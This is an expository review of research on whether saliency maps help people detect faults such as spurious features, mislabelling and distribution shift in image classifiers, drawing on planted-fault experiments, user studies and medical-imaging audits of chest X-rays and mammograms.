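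Most saliency methods correctly marked the background. The researchers compared each map with an ideal mask, bright on the background and dark on the animal, using the structural similarity index (SSIM) from the earlier randomisation tests, on which identical images score 1. The plain gradient scored 0.62, but VarGrad, one of the best methods in the ROAR test, scored only 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, which was weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal. That comparison is too easy, because a method that merely copied edges from the picture would give much the same map with or without the animal.

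The maps helped less with the other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like its map from a network trained on the right label (SSIM of 0.73 or more for every method). The cause may be the network rather than the maps, since a network trained on one dog labelled "bird" among thousands of correctly labelled dogs may still treat it as a dog. Resetting the weights of the upper layers left the maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods unchanged, as in the 2018 tests.

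The last fault was giving a network the wrong kind of picture. For a picture of clothing, the gradient map from a network trained on birds and dogs had an SSIM of 0.70 with the map from a network trained on clothing. Yet the rank correlation between the two maps' pixel values was only about 0.001. Someone checking the map by eye could easily miss that the network had not been trained on clothing.

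Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready for sale. The faulty version discussed below was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background.

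| Map shown | Average rating, sound classifier | Average rating, classifier trained on spurious backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants firmly rejected classifiers with scrambled training labels or a reset top layer, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which anyone could see without a map. The classifier trained on spurious backgrounds is more interesting because the photographs had the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions should mostly have been right. Most participants said that the map for this classifier did not highlight what they expected.

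Some people would still have recommended this classifier, as the researchers emphasise, but a drop of more than 1.5 points for two of the maps is a sizeable effect. It is unclear whether the maps caused the drop, because no group rated the classifiers without them, and a Chihuahua against a blue sky or a pug on a highway might arouse suspicion by itself. Integrated gradients did not help, as participants rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one.

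### Faults that nobody mentioned

A tester usually doesn't know which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added three signals to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared only in images of one class. For the hand X-rays, which the network sorted into five stages of growth, that class was "pre-puberty".

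To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They then compared gradient maps of tagged images with a mask that marked only the tag.

| SSIM between gradient map and tag mask | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
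|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Network that doesn't | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps of sound networks, in the second row, matched the tag mask almost as well as the maps in the first row, and on the dogs they matched it better. The gradients may really be large on the tag, as they were on the empty block in BlockMNIST. SSIM may also overstate the match, because the mask and many saliency maps are dark almost everywhere. Either way, a bright tag in a map is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

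For the blurred background, the similarity for faulty networks was only 0.13 to 0.29. A blur has no clear outline for a saliency map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a real hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray, which probably has no single location in the image either.

A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one. On those images, the gradient maps of faulty and sound networks for hand X-rays had an SSIM of 0.37, a weak resemblance by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but the researchers' measure doesn't compare two sound networks, whose noisy maps might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, again by comparing networks with and without the fault. Such a comparison can show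 that the maps contain information about the fault, but it is less useful to someone who has no clean copy of their classifier.

The 2022 study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same kind of five-point scale, but this time some saw no explanation. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

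| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The method in the last row shows people the training images that most affected a prediction.

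No type of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty classifier unless they had been warned, and even then only TCAV did, which requires someone to think of the concept first. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective in both groups. The table supports a slightly milder reading, because people with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, while people with no explanation did not. The maps may therefore have made people hesitate. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who hesitates without knowing why may still approve the classifier.

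### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Such faults could do the most harm in medical imaging, where researchers can also compare the maps with outlines drawn by experts. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021), one of two chest X-ray studies that shaped later work, set four requirements. A map should find the abnormality, change when the network's weights are randomized, and stay similar both when the same design is retrained and when a different design is used. All eight methods tested failed at least one requirement.

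The last two requirements are debatable, because two networks that rely on different evidence should have different maps. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to detect or outline an abnormality if the aim is to locate it, and this advice is harder to dispute.

Radiologists also disagree about where an abnormality ends, so a low overlap with one expert's outline is hard to interpret. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) therefore used two independent sets of outlines for ten findings, one as the reference and the other to measure how well human experts match it. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 network generally did best among the seven saliency methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 27% lower than the human experts', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often.

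The averages combine very different results. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the experts', while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56% higher. The most puzzling result was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Perhaps the map is too coarse to show a thin tube, or perhaps the network recognises the device from something nearby. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether such errors come from the map or the network.

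A saliency map can also look correct when there is a problem with the classifier. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays, which reduced a commercial prototype's AUC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps. Experts identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so neither the X-rays nor the maps would reliably have alerted them to the problem.

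### Mammograms of dense breasts

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) went further in separating the image, the map and the classifier. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, so it can hide them. If saliency maps are also worse in dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable maps.

The audit used 1,345 mammogram views of malignant lesions from 751 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the lesions. Three kinds of network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) were trained to separate malignant from benign lesions, and each view was classified by a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. Jaheen then computed maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

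A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of the others. A second measure, the energy lift, compares the map's brightness inside and outside the lesion:

lift = log₂ [ (E/π) / ((1 − E)/(1 − π)) ]

Here E is the lesion's share of the map's total brightness and π is its share of the breast's area. If a lesion covers 1% of the breast and gets 2% of the brightness, it is about twice as bright per pixel as the rest, and the lift is about 1 bit. A uniform map has a lift of 0 whatever the size of the lesion. (The audit also mixes in 1% of a uniform map, so that a lesion with no brightness doesn't give minus infinity.)

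The table gives the score in dense breasts minus the score in other breasts, before and after adjusting for differences between the cases.

| Map | Hits per 100 lesions, raw | Adjusted | Lift in bits, raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Lesion type accounted for most of the adjustment. In dense breasts, 59% of lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in other breasts. The lift for calcifications was 1.81 bits lower than for solid masses. This 27-point difference in the share of calcifications would produce a gap of about 0.27 × 1.81 ≈ 0.5 bits even if density had no effect on the map.

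It isn't certain that this part of the gap should be adjusted away, because dense tissue may hide masses while leaving calcifications visible, in which case density affects which lesions end up in the data. When Jaheen adjusted only for the view, the breast's area and an indicator of the image's scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits.

After correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's adjusted lift gap was significant. That gap came mostly from EfficientNet. When each method had its own adjustment, it shrank to −0.24 bits and was no longer significant. The evidence therefore strongly supports a raw difference between patients, but not an effect of density among comparable lesions.

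### Why the audit needed controls

Grad-CAM's hit rates of 44% in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense breasts need to be compared with the rates for randomly placed peaks. A random peak hits more often when the lesion is large or the breast is small, and the dense breasts in this collection were smaller. Random peaks would have hit about 1.2 percentage points more often in dense breasts, so the difference in chance level can't explain why Grad-CAM's peaks hit 14 points less often there.

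Another possibility is that lesions in dense breasts stand out less. To measure this, Jaheen made a map without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots. This map's lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so about half of Grad-CAM's raw gap of 0.86 bits could come from the image. After correction for the number of tests, the remaining gap was significantly larger than zero only for occlusion.

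If the gap came only from the way Grad-CAM processes dense images, it would also appear in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These networks showed no gap, either with Grad-CAM or with integrated gradients on ResNet-50, so learned weights must play a part.

Saporta and colleagues couldn't settle whether a map misses the lesion because the map is wrong or because the network relies on something else. Jaheen measured networks' reliance on the lesion by filling it in from the surrounding tissue and recording how far the malignancy score fell, minus the average fall when patches of the same shape were filled in elsewhere. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, before and after adjustment, although the adjusted result was exploratory and its interval only just excluded zero. Their AUC was also lower in dense breasts, at 0.755 compared with 0.820.

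Some of the maps that missed a lesion in a dense breast may therefore have represented the classifier accurately. A radiologist might dismiss such a map as a bad explanation when it showed a real weakness in the classifier. Filling in the lesion revealed this weakness, and that test requires an outline of the lesion but no saliency map.

The audit used one collection of digitised film. Every image contains a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so it doesn't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely. It didn't include plain gradient maps, and no radiologists used any of the maps during the audit.

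### Liking a map

Many studies ask people whether they like an explanation, which is much easier than planting a fault in the classifier and seeing who finds it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and a "smoothed" network, which was also adversarially trained but blurs its hidden feature maps after an early layer.

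Each student rated 60 maps of ten clothing pictures from Fashion MNIST and ten small photographs from CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation "provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and that they trusted the classification based on the explanation. They also picked the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side. The table also lists each network's accuracy and the faithfulness of its gradient maps under the ROAD removal test, where higher scores mean more faithful maps.

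| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

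The students clearly preferred the maps from the two robust networks and described the ordinary ones as too noisy. But they gave the lowest trust ratings to the network that was right most often. The robust networks withstand attacks far better, which might be a good reason to trust them, but a saliency map doesn't show that. On Fashion MNIST, the overall trust rating rose by one point while faithfulness hardly changed, so the preference seems to depend much more on how the maps look than on how faithful they are.

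 The ratings come from both sets of pictures, and on CIFAR-10 faithfulness rose only slightly.

These ratings don't measure whether people can find faults. None of the three networks had a deliberately planted fault, and nobody asked the students to name the feature a network used or predict its next answer. A more informative experiment would train all three kinds of network to rely on the same hospital tag, add versions of each without this fault, and ask people to pick out the faulty ones. If the smoother maps helped, people would make fewer mistakes with them, regardless of how they rated the maps' appearance.

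Low ratings are no better as evidence. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the explanations they saw. One complaint was that a map shows which parts of the image the system relies on but not how confident it is. That is a reasonable objection to using the map during an operation, but the map might help an engineer notice that the system depends on an instrument at the edge of the frame.

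*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that such studies tend to merge: whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and whether the explanation makes sense to an expert. A map can meet either criterion without meeting the other. The paper also reports that a panel of 37 experts considered performance and generalisability essential for AI tests in cancer care, but classed explainability as recommended, not mandatory.

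### When a map has helped

In the experiments with planted faults, gradient maps worked best when the fault was visible and had a definite place in the image, such as a tag, a stripe or a background behind an animal. The image also has to contain the fault, and the map has to be for the class that the fault favours. Adebayo and colleagues give both conditions in their advice to practitioners. For example, if a tag is associated with "pre-puberty", a map of the "post-puberty" score may not show the tag, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't show it.

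The viewer also needs a reason to suspect the bright region. Anyone can see that a bamboo forest isn't part of a dog, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a bright patch of breast tissue is irrelevant. Networks without the fault also had large gradients on the tag, so it helps to compare the map with one from a network known to ignore the tag.

By the time a tester can meet all these conditions, they can usually run a more direct test. Someone who suspects the tag can paste it onto a hundred untagged X-rays and count how many change class, which is how the researchers established the fault. The map is more valuable earlier, as an easy way to find features to test. The searches for spurious features in ImageNet used heatmaps to help find suspects such as bird feeders, which the researchers then tested on photographs.
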